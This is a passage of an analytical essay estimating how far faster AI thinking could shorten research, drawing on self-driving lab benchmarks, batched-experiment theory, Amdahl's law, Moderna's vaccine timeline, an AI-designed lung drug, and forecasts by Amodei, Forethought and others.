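In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed measurements, mostly from materials science, of how many experiments an optimiser saves. They divided the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result by the number the optimiser needs. Across 33 comparisons, this ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

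Most of the 33 compare the optimiser with choosing experiments at random, which is not how a good scientist chooses them. Only one compares an optimiser directly with people. The optimiser needed ten trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the people needed 13 or 14, a factor of 1.3.

Optimisers do better when there are more conditions to adjust. Adesiji and colleagues describe a test in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they had some knowledge of chemistry, which the optimiser lacked. By the 15th experiment the optimiser was ahead, and within 50 it found the best combination, which none of the chemists found.

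A better starting model can also help a lot. In one of the 33 comparisons, researchers looked for the toughest shape for a small printed structure. An optimiser that started with computer simulation results needed a tenth as many physical tests as one that started without them. A fast mind could help in this way in any field where simulations are reasonably accurate.

The median of 6 is a rough guide at best. In 19 of the comparisons, the software chose from a table of old results, and nobody ran new experiments. In the seven where researchers physically carried out both sets of experiments, the median was 18, but two of those seven come from the same study. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a comparison that makes their system look bad. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, and only 40% of them reported any comparison.

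The factor also measures the saving in experiments rather than in days. Someone picking recipes at random needs 69 tries for an even chance of finding one of the best 1%, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about a half. A sixfold saving cuts that to about 12. But if each choice depends on the previous result, those 12 have to run in sequence, whereas the 69 random tries could all run at once. If a test takes a day and the laboratory has room for all 69, choosing at random finishes 11 days sooner.

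### Trading extra tests for fewer rounds

A round is a set of experiments that run at the same time, and the next set has to wait for its results. When equipment is plentiful and each test is slow, the number of rounds matters more than the number of tests.

Suppose the gardener wants to find the weakest of 1,000 strengths of fertiliser that damages his tomatoes. He knows that the strongest one does, and that anything stronger than a harmful dose is also harmful. Each test takes a month. If he tests one plant at a time and always picks the middle of the remaining range, he needs ten tests. With more plants he can finish sooner:

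| Rounds | Plants in each round | Plants in total | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 1 |

Going from ten rounds to three saves him seven months and takes only 17 more plants. Going from two rounds to one saves just one month and takes another 937 plants. Software can do the extra planning in a case this simple. Designing a thousand useful experiments at once is much harder when they all differ, but a fast mind would have time to do it.

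Bayesian optimisation can also work in rounds. The chemist could test the five most promising recipes together, as long as her rule for choosing them prevents all five from being nearly the same.

### Changing many things at once

Experimenters can also reduce the number of tests by changing several variables in each. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. If an experimenter randomises one variable at a time, she may need N − 1. If she can randomise any number of them together, she never needs more than

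⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999. *Think Twice* suggested that ten well-chosen experiments might replace a thousand but gave no example. This is one, at least in theory.

With eight variables, for example, each gets its own binary number from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. If the variable left alone still varies with the randomised one, whatever values the other variables take, the randomised one directly causes it.

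If it doesn't, either the second causes the first or there is no direct link between them. The experimenter can tell which by running a fourth experiment in which she records without changing anything. Eight variables therefore take four experiments instead of seven. When the number of variables is not a power of two, she can arrange the other experiments so that she doesn't need the recording-only one, which means 1,000 variables take ten experiments instead of eleven.

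She can plan all ten in advance because none depends on another's result. With ten laboratories, she could run them all in a single round.

These figures are a best case because Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment gives perfect data. An experiment that randomises 500 variables at once might need an enormous number of plants or cells to show the effect of each. They also assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones and that there are no feedback loops, but genes often regulate each other in loops. If hidden causes are possible, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that about 2 log₂ N experiments are enough for N variables, or 20 for 1,000 variables. An experimenter who can change only ten of the 1,000 variables at a time may need about 265 experiments.

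### How few rounds can be enough

Doctors comparing two treatments can't wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next, because outcomes take months to appear. They treat patients in groups and use each group's outcomes to plan the next. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, calculated how much worse this works than learning after every patient.

The loss is measured as the total benefit that patients miss by getting the worse treatment. The first group is small, and half of its patients get each of the two treatments. If one treatment is clearly better, everybody afterwards gets that one. Otherwise the next, larger group is split the same way, and the last group gets whichever treatment has done better on average. With three groups and 10,000 patients, the doctors would check the results after a few hundred patients and again after about 2,000.

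With T patients in M groups, the loss in the worst case grows roughly as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

If the doctors could learn after every patient, it would grow as the square root of T. For 10,000 patients the formula gives:

| Number of groups | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 460 |
| 3 | 190 |
| 4 | 140 |
| 5 | 120 |
| Learning after every patient | 100 |

These numbers leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how the loss shrinks, not how many patients would suffer. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first two or three extra groups. The number needed to get close to the best possible result hardly grows with the size of the trial, and is between three and four for both 10,000 and a million patients.

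Perchet and colleagues give the example of a treatment whose outcome doctors can measure only after six months. Their method would take a year and a half. An established method that updates more often could use up to 56 groups, which would take 28 years.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result from two options to any number. In its simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, running the trials in four rounds worked almost as well as updating after every trial. A method that does well in the worst case can still waste trials when one option is obviously better, and avoiding that waste takes more rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of trials is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor of the best possible in easy cases too.

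All of this work assumes that the options stay the same throughout and that results are independent of each other. Perchet and colleagues' method also assumes that the experimenter knows the total number of trials in advance. Drug trials come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but much research doesn't, because an early result often suggests an option nobody had thought of. Bednorz and Müller could not have listed the superconductor that works at 93 degrees above absolute zero before they had found the one that works at 35. Running more tests in parallel can't remove a round whose experiments depend on an idea from the previous round.

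### GPT-5 and 480 plates of protein

A self-driving laboratory combines these methods, with software choosing the experiments and robots carrying them out. In one of the largest projects so far, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how they used this system to make protein more cheaply.

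The laboratory made the protein without living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of burst bacteria and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. GPT-5 chose the amounts. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out, and the robots mixed the rest on plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, in four copies each, along with control samples. The mixtures sat for about 20 hours, and then an instrument measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

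Over six months the system completed six rounds, testing 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures.) The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team achieved in 2025, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

It is hard to tell how much of this saving is due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the other team's paper. Around the same time, they also switched to a better DNA template and improved the preparation of the bacterial extract. Costs fell sharply in that round, and any of these changes could have helped. The 40% is also measured against the other team's published figure. To isolate the value of GPT-5's choices, somebody would have to run an ordinary optimiser in the same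 laboratory with the same ingredients.

People still prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average on some plates. GPT-5 flagged this in its notes, and the researchers reduced the typical spread to 17% by diluting some ingredients and replacing others that were clogging up the solutions. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and the researchers bought those that were for sale, which excluded most of the enzymes.

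The robots' plates poorly reproduced conditions in the containers that mattered, because mixtures get less oxygen in tiny wells. Researchers therefore retested promising mixtures by hand in small tubes. The cheapest mixture made about 3 grams of protein per litre in a tube but only 0.3 in a 384-well plate. An optimiser given only the plate results could easily have rejected it. OpenAI notes that the result covers a single protein and a single production system.

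Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months. Even allowing for plates that had to wait their turn, most of the time must have gone into preparing, scheduling, measuring and fixing things rather than into the biology itself. Faster planning and more robots could shorten some of that work without speeding up the reactions.

### Yeast hypotheses at Chalmers

While the Ginkgo project searched for a better recipe, a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that tests explanations, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about brewer's yeast for logical rules. It combined these rules with chemical measurements of yeast cells to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments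 to test some of these hypotheses and translated the designs into instructions for the laboratory's machines.

Several predictions failed. For example, the system predicted that the amino acid arginine would protect yeast from lithium, but it didn't. Another failed prediction was more useful. The system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results did not support its proposed mechanism. It then used the new measurements to look for a substance that could better explain resistance, and picked out aminoadipate. In the next experiment, growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre.

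The second experiment could not have been in the first round, because the idea for it came from the first round's measurements. A large enough screen might have included aminoadipate by luck, but screening every chemical in the cell at several doses would have been a far bigger experiment.

The system also avoided at least one new experiment by using data from an earlier one. It had proposed that proline helps yeast resist formic acid, then found in its own database that an earlier experiment had used proline as a control. Those results contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave it lower priority. The system could make this check because it had stored the conditions of the earlier experiment along with the result.

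The Brighter Side of News reports that people still had to carry plates between machines and refill supplies. They also chose the subject and set the limits on what the system could do. The hypotheses were fairly simple ones about how one chemical affects yeast in the presence of another.

### A-Lab's disputed compounds

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic materials. Robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and identify the products with X-rays, and software uses the results to choose the next recipe. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, its team reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days and presented them as new.

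Leeman and colleagues (2024) disputed this, arguing that the laboratory had not made any new material. By their count, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the metal atoms are mixed at random. Like GNoME's, the predictions had assumed that each metal occupies its own sites in the crystal. The two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the critics thought the automatic analysis was not good enough to tell them apart.

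Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the team later corrected the paper. The robots had quickly made real powders, but there were mistakes, mostly in identifying the powders and judging whether anyone had made them before. More thinking could have caught some of these mistakes, because an expert needed only the published data and the older literature to object. In other cases, a chemist would need a more sensitive measurement to find out how the atoms are arranged.

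According to Sisson, A-Lab now gets through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If people have to check each surprising result, the rate of confirmed discoveries will rise by less, as happened with software when programmers produced code faster than reviewers could check it.

### What still stops the robots

A-Lab works through the night without staff, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty jar stops it. According to Sisson, the system then alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the fault. A fast AI could check the cameras and diagnose the fault, but it could clear a jammed rack only if a robot arm could reach it.

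Small failure rates add up over long procedures. AutoDNA, a system that runs DNA experiments from plain-language requests, uses more than 20 instruments and over 9,300 steps for its most complicated job, storing data in DNA. If every step worked 99.99% of the time, the whole job would finish without a fault only about 39% of the time, so real systems have to detect faults and recover from them. AutoDNA's software also tracks which machines are free, which tripled the number of experiments it could complete when several users shared the equipment.

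In *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, Mahajan (2026) argues, after talking to people who run and build automated laboratories, that most laboratory procedures can be automated but often aren't worth automating. A machine that moves liquids between tubes can repeat a task thousands of times, but somebody has to program it for each new task. If programming takes 80 hours and automation saves an hour per run, it takes 80 runs to recover the time, and a scientist exploring a new question may change the procedure after five.

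Faster thinking would clearly help with programming robots. If an AI could write and test a program in a minute, robots would be worth using for jobs that people now do by hand. AI systems already write such programs, though some of the programs still fail when the robot runs them. Faster programming would not help with work that needs a different machine altogether, such as operating on a mouse or collecting mud from a lake.

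### Borrowing human hands

Until robots can do those jobs, an AI can ask people to do them. If a mind running at 10,000 times human speed gives a technician a 30-second task, it waits about three and a half days in its own time before giving the next instruction. It could direct other technicians in the meantime. In principle, it could supervise 10,000 people and give each of them as much attention as a human supervising only that person full-time.

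The instructions would help only if people can learn enough laboratory skill from words. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models. The main outcome was completing a set of laboratory tasks, which about 5% of the people with AI did, compared with about 7% of those without. That difference could easily be due to chance.

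So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. But the result is evidence against the idea that an AI could hire untrained people and get expert work from them within weeks. It is weaker evidence about trained technicians, who already know how to handle the equipment and might mainly need to be told what to do next. An AI with money could hire them through contract laboratories, as drug companies do.

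## How much faster thinking shortens a whole research project

A company that hires a contract laboratory still has to wait for the lab's results, and later for patients, factories and regulators. How much sooner a fast mind could finish the project depends on how much of the project's time is spent thinking and whether better thinking can also reduce the waiting.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose thinking takes a share p of a project's time and everything else takes the remaining 1 − p. If a mind thinks k times faster, the thinking takes p/k and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old total, 1, by the new total gives the speed-up of the whole project:

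S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps little when much of a program has to run one step after another. If thinking takes half of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000), the speedup of the whole project is S = 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or only about 2.

| Thinking's share of the time | Project speed-up, k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
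|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

A mind that thinks 100 times faster would finish a project ten times sooner only if thinking originally took up 91% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that only the speed of thinking changes. The project still needs the same experiments, in the same order, and each takes as long as before. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with a faster computer usually give it bigger problems instead of solving the same ones in less time. A fast mind could similarly put far more thought into each experiment, and might then need fewer of them.

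### Thought, rounds and waits

A slightly longer formula allows for this. Let H be the time the thinking would take at human speed, R the number of rounds of experiments and w the wait for each round. The project then takes

T = H/k + R × w.

Suppose a project needs two years of thought and eight rounds of a year each:

| Change, added to those above | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) |
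|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.02 | 8 | 8.02 |
| Half as many rounds | 0.02 | 4 | 4.02 |
| Each round takes a quarter as long | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |

Fast thinking becomes more valuable as laboratories get quicker. Faster thinking by itself saves a fifth of the time. With the same cuts to the rounds and waits, a human team would still need three years, two of them for thinking, while the fast mind would finish in just over a third of that time.

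Faster thinking can also reduce the number of experimental rounds. Suppose a project takes eight one-year rounds and two years of human thought, and that halving the rounds takes ten times as much thought. People would have to think for 20 years to save four years of waiting, which wouldn't be worthwhile. A mind running at 100 times human speed would do the same thinking in 0.2 years and finish the project in 4.2 years instead of 8.02. Choosing experiments carefully and running them in parallel can reduce the number of rounds, but not when the idea for each experiment comes from the result of the last.

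The formula leaves out the thinking that researchers do while an experiment runs. If they did all their thinking during experiments, the project in the table would take eight years at human speed, and a faster mind would save no time unless it reduced the number of rounds or shortened the waits.

### How Moderna's vaccine took eleven months

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme case because designing it took almost no time. On 11 January 2020 the Chinese authorities shared the new virus's genetic sequence. Two days later, Moderna and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the vaccine's sequence, according to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. Moderna completed the first batch for human use on 7 February, and a volunteer received the first dose in March. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December, according to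 *Stéphane Bancel*, a profile of Moderna's chief executive by the law firm Goodwin. The authorisation came on the 18th, 342 days after the Chinese authorities shared the sequence.

The two days of design were 0.6% of that time. Instant design would have brought the authorisation forward to 16 December. People also had to think about trials, factories and data during the other 340 days, so thinking took up more than 0.6% of the time, but most of those days went into making the vaccine, injecting people and waiting.

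The two days also depended on years of earlier experiments. The vaccine makes the body's cells produce the virus's spike protein, which trains the immune system best if it keeps the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. According to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*, NIH researchers had already found two small changes that hold the spikes of related coronaviruses in that shape. Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the NIH and Moderna had also been planning a test of how quickly they could respond to a new virus. Moderna's record until then was ten months, for its Zika vaccine. With an unfamiliar kind of virus, the designers would probably have needed experiments before choosing a sequence.

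Vaccine development usually takes about ten years or longer, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Faster design accounts for little of the time saved on COVID-19 vaccines. Governments and companies saved time mostly by shortening the waits, and they shortened some waits much more than others.

The hardest waits to shorten were biological. In Moderna's main trial, volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second dose, so no volunteer could provide evidence of protection in the first six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the disease. By late November, 196 people had caught it, 185 of them in the placebo group.

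More volunteers can shorten that second wait. Suppose one unvaccinated person in 500 falls ill each month. A placebo group of 15,000 would then have 30 cases a month and reach 150 in five months, while a group of 30,000 would take two and a half months. But recruiting more people also takes time. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers in three months, helped by government money, many clinics and public eagerness to end the pandemic.

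Companies usually wait to set up manufacturing until a vaccine has been shown to work, because factories are expensive and most candidates fail. For Moderna's vaccine, funders paid for manufacturing in advance. Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, lists a US government award of up to $483 million on 16 April and a deal on 1 May to make up to a billion doses a year. The FDA did not clear the second phase of trials until 12 May. If the vaccine had failed, the early spending would have been wasted but would not have caused any delay.

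Regulators shortened some of the waits that their own rules create. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that development mostly followed traditional practice, but some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. The FDA still wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their second dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within weeks. A cleverer regulator might have set a shorter period, but only by accepting more risk.

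### The timetable of an AI-designed drug

Most drugs take longer. According to the FDA's guide for patients, Phase 1 trials last several months, Phase 2 trials several months to two years, and Phase 3 trials one to four years. But drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. Much of the extra time probably goes into recruiting patients, planning the next trial and raising money for it.

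Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs whose target and molecule both came from AI, is an example of a project with fast design. Insilico Medicine found the target at the end of 2019. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that getting from there to a molecule worth developing took roughly 18 months. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself.

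"But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said in July 2026, as quoted by Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The first Phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). With the later dates that Proffitt gives, the whole schedule looks like this:

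| Stage | Months | What mainly sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | 18 | Design, and making and testing molecules |
| From chosen molecule to first Phase 3 patient | about 63 | Safety tests, earlier trials and the gaps between them |
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 | Finding patients and clinics |
| Treating the last patient | 12 | Trial design and the slow course of the disease |
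| From last treatment to application | 4 | Analysis and paperwork |
| Regulator's review | 6 | Rules and staff |

That comes to 129 months, or almost 11 years, if everything goes well and the drug works. If the first stage had taken the usual three to five years, the total would have been about 12 to 14 years, so AI may have shortened the project by between an eighth and a quarter. Cutting the first stage from 18 months to nothing would save another 14%. Faster thinking alone could not save that much, because Insilico's chemists had to make the molecules and test them in cells and animals during those months.

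Recruitment is the longest single wait in Phase 3, longer than any set by biology. Enrolling 320 patients in 26 months means about 12 a month, or one roughly every four months at each of the 50 or so clinics the company expects to need. Moderna enrolled about 10,000 people a month, but it could accept healthy adults, and far fewer people have this lung disease. Better use of hospital records might find patients sooner, and more clinics would help as long as enough patients exist.

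Biology also accounts for only part of the long stretch before Phase 3. Patients in the Phase 2 trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, and the favourable results came in 2024, yet the next trial started in September 2026. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company did save a round of testing by skipping a larger Phase 2 trial in China. It is relying instead on a trial of 71 patients. Insilico Medicine reported that lung capacity in that trial rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres among those on placebo. If the small trial was misleading, the company will find out in late 2029.

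### Amodei's limits on what intelligence can do

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects biology to advance ten times faster as a result, even though the AI would still have to wait for experiments. He rejects both the idea that it would solve everything within days and the idea that slow experiments would make it nearly useless.

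He borrows the economist's question of how much one more unit of something adds when other things are in short supply. An air force with plenty of pilots but no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could limit what more intelligence adds:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
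- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and institutions, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of them.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

In the project formula, missing data and complexity add rounds, and slow cells and slow institutions lengthen each wait. Amodei thinks only physical laws are completely fixed. Over time, an AI could develop a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help reform how trials work. He expects the limits to be strongest at first and to weaken as AI finds ways around them.

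Dario Amodei estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He calls this a guess and bases it on the view that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold, because the same few people often make several of these discoveries, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and successful projects are often small and poorly funded. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

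Amdahl's law makes it hard to speed up a project tenfold through faster thinking alone, because few biology projects can spend 91% of their time on thinking. But a field can also produce results faster by running more projects at once, even if no single project finishes sooner. A field that runs 100 five-year projects at a time completes 20 a year. With 1,000 such projects it would complete 200 a year, although the extra results would start to arrive only after five years. The field would also need ten times as many laboratories, unless it chose experiments well enough to need fewer.

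Parallel work cannot shorten a chain of discoveries that each depend on the one before. If a century of progress in biology contains a chain of ten discoveries, and each takes at least a year of experiments, that progress will take at least ten years, however many laboratories work on it. This is why Amodei can be open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Nobody knows whether the longest chain is closer to ten discoveries than to three or thirty.

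### Whether discoveries could have come earlier

Amodei gives CRISPR gene editing as an example of a discovery that came late. He says scientists had known of the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The history only partly supports him. In 1987 researchers in Osaka noticed odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA but did not know what the repeats did. In 2005 three groups compared sequences in databases and reported that the DNA between the repeats often matched the DNA of viruses. A fast mind could have made that comparison in moments, but only after the databases contained enough sequences. Biologists did not publish the first complete genome of a bacterium until 1995.

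Experiments on yoghurt bacteria showed in 2007 that the system protects against viruses. Other researchers worked out its parts, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues programmed it to cut chosen DNA in a test tube. The next year, several groups used it to edit human cells. A faster mind might have spotted the viral matches a few years sooner and then gone straight to the right experiments, perhaps saving most of a decade. For much of the other 15 years, the necessary data didn't exist.

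Amodei's other evidence can be read in more than one way. The same people may make several discoveries because they are unusually skilled, but one success also brings a scientist more money, better equipment and stronger students. Small projects look impressive in hindsight because nobody keeps a list of the ones that failed. He also mentions promising research that stalled because other scientists wouldn't support it. An AI could keep thinking about an unfashionable idea for almost nothing, but it would still have to persuade somebody to pay for the laboratory work.

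Biologists may still be able to make better use of what they know. The hot-air balloons that nobody built in ancient times and the fish-oil papers that nobody combined support that claim. But the evidence above suggests that the delays Amodei has in mind come partly from missing ideas and partly from missing data, and that thinking would supply only the ideas.

### Whether better drugs need shorter trials

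Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on the drugs. Most drugs help only a little, and small benefits are hard to detect. On this point the statistics are on his side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a standard trial needs about

16 / d²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the size of the effect divided by the typical variation between patients. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter. At the 12 patients a month that Insilico expects to recruit, the difference is large:

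| Effect, d | Patients in both groups | Months to recruit them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 11 |
| 1 | 32 | 3 |

A very effective drug could therefore save years of recruitment, but it would not shorten the treatment if the benefit takes a year to appear. Small trials also miss rare harms. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

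Amodei points out that COVID-19 vaccines were authorised in nine months, which matches the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation, and says that two months would arguably have been enough. The design of Moderna's trial makes two months look too short. The trial did not count illnesses in the first six weeks, so less than three weeks would have been left to collect cases. At one illness per 500 unvaccinated people a month, collecting 150 cases in that time would take about a quarter of a million volunteers, all injected on the first day. Regulators could have judged the vaccine by antibody levels instead, but nobody yet knew what level protected people.

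His longer allowance of about a year for each drug is more plausible for treatments that work quickly and well, but much less so for ageing, Kelly's main example. Amodei thinks AI-driven biology might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he concedes in a footnote that people may not know by then that it has happened. He hopes for a reliable measure of ageing that responds within months. Somebody would still have to check that people who improve on the measure live longer, which could take decades in healthy adults.

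### Faster forecasts

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Another quoted a footnote where Amodei had already addressed this objection, saying he expects AI to keep improving but other limits to constrain its effect on science. This reader doubted that anyone could rule out ways to ease or avoid those limits if far more intellectual effort went into the problem than civilisation has ever spent on any subject. A third expected human-like robots to make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people.

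OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein project gives some support to the idea that robots could speed up experiments, since incubations took less than 3% of its six months. In the rentosertib trial, robots could not have shortened the 12 months of treatment. The argument that there may be unknown ways around the limits is harder to assess. It is a good reason not to be certain of Amodei's figure, but it provides no alternative figure because it doesn't include a specific shortcut or an estimate of the time needed to develop one.

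*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a different method to reach an estimate similar to Amodei's, and applies it to technology in general. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the amount they need for the same work falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would increase AI research effort 25-fold each year. If they continued for two years after AI effort had caught up with human effort, AI effort would grow 625-fold in that time. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

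The growth rates come from measured trends, though the paper itself calls some of them rough. The inference from more research effort to faster progress has weaker support. Six hundred times as many researchers could think of more experiments and choose better ones, but they could not make a cell culture grow faster, and if ideas are easier to produce than laboratory space, most will have to wait. The paper accounts for some of this by predicting the most explosive progress in subjects like mathematics and computer science, and less in those that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. Its claim of a century's progress in a decade is therefore about technology as a whole, and its view on drugs is closer to the sceptics' than that claim suggests.

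The paper also retells the last century at ten times the speed to show how disruptive such a decade would be. In that version, about 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The actual gap was six and a half years, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went into huge plants for producing uranium and plutonium. Physicists who thought ten times faster would still have had to wait for somebody to build the plants.

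### Slower forecasts

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 reply to Bostrom, mainly argues that his case for AI becoming vastly superhuman within days or hours assumes the fast progress it is meant to establish. The essay adds that experiments and construction would slow such an AI down. New technologies need prototypes, and computers cannot speed up the tests those prototypes require. An AI that wanted power over the world would also need energy, raw materials, factories and permits, which by the essay's estimate would realistically take many years or even decades to secure. Better machines could speed up construction, but they would have to be built first.

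One reader commented on the essay that tiny machines able to copy themselves every 100 seconds would solve the problem. In two hours, 72 doublings would turn one machine into more than a thousand billion billion. Another reader replied that the raw materials may be spread too thinly to collect at that rate. A stronger defence of the essay is that its argument is about the time before such machines exist. Fast copying would speed up construction after the invention, but it doesn't by itself suggest that the invention would come quickly. The essay is weaker where it treats existing factories as irrelevant, because an AI with money could rent much of what it needed, as Moderna did when it signed a manufacturing deal with another company.

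Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the main delay comes even later. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged their buildings and changed how their staff worked.

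This argument is good for hospitals, courts and power stations, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules are strict. It is less convincing for products that don't require people to change their habits, such as COVID-19 vaccines, which were given in billions of doses in the year after the first authorisations. Narayanan and Kapoor are also answering a different question from Amodei's, so both forecasts could be right. A cure could come early and still take years to reach most patients.

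### The estimates nobody has made

These forecasts all concern science or society in general. The research organisation Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody has worked out how long a particular technology would take. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects an AI civilisation to develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, a year or two after it starts inventing technology. Epoch AI finds rapid improvement of AI itself quite plausible, but argues that people have thought much less about how hard it would be to develop the spacecraft.

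Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it exactly, and estimating the time or resources needed to develop it. The estimate should state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, and what equipment they control. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build. He found that the system could double in size on a scale of weeks.

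A new lung drug is an easier case because rentosertib's schedule provides a starting point. I assume, generously, that the first 18 months of that schedule were all thinking. If an AI thinks instantly and nothing else changes, the drug takes 111 months, or just over nine years. If the AI can also recruit the Phase 3 patients in six months instead of 26, the drug takes about seven and a half years. If it can also get from the chosen molecule to Phase 3 in two years, the total falls to a little over four years. The AI thinks equally fast in all three cases, so the total depends on what one assumes about patients, trials and regulators.

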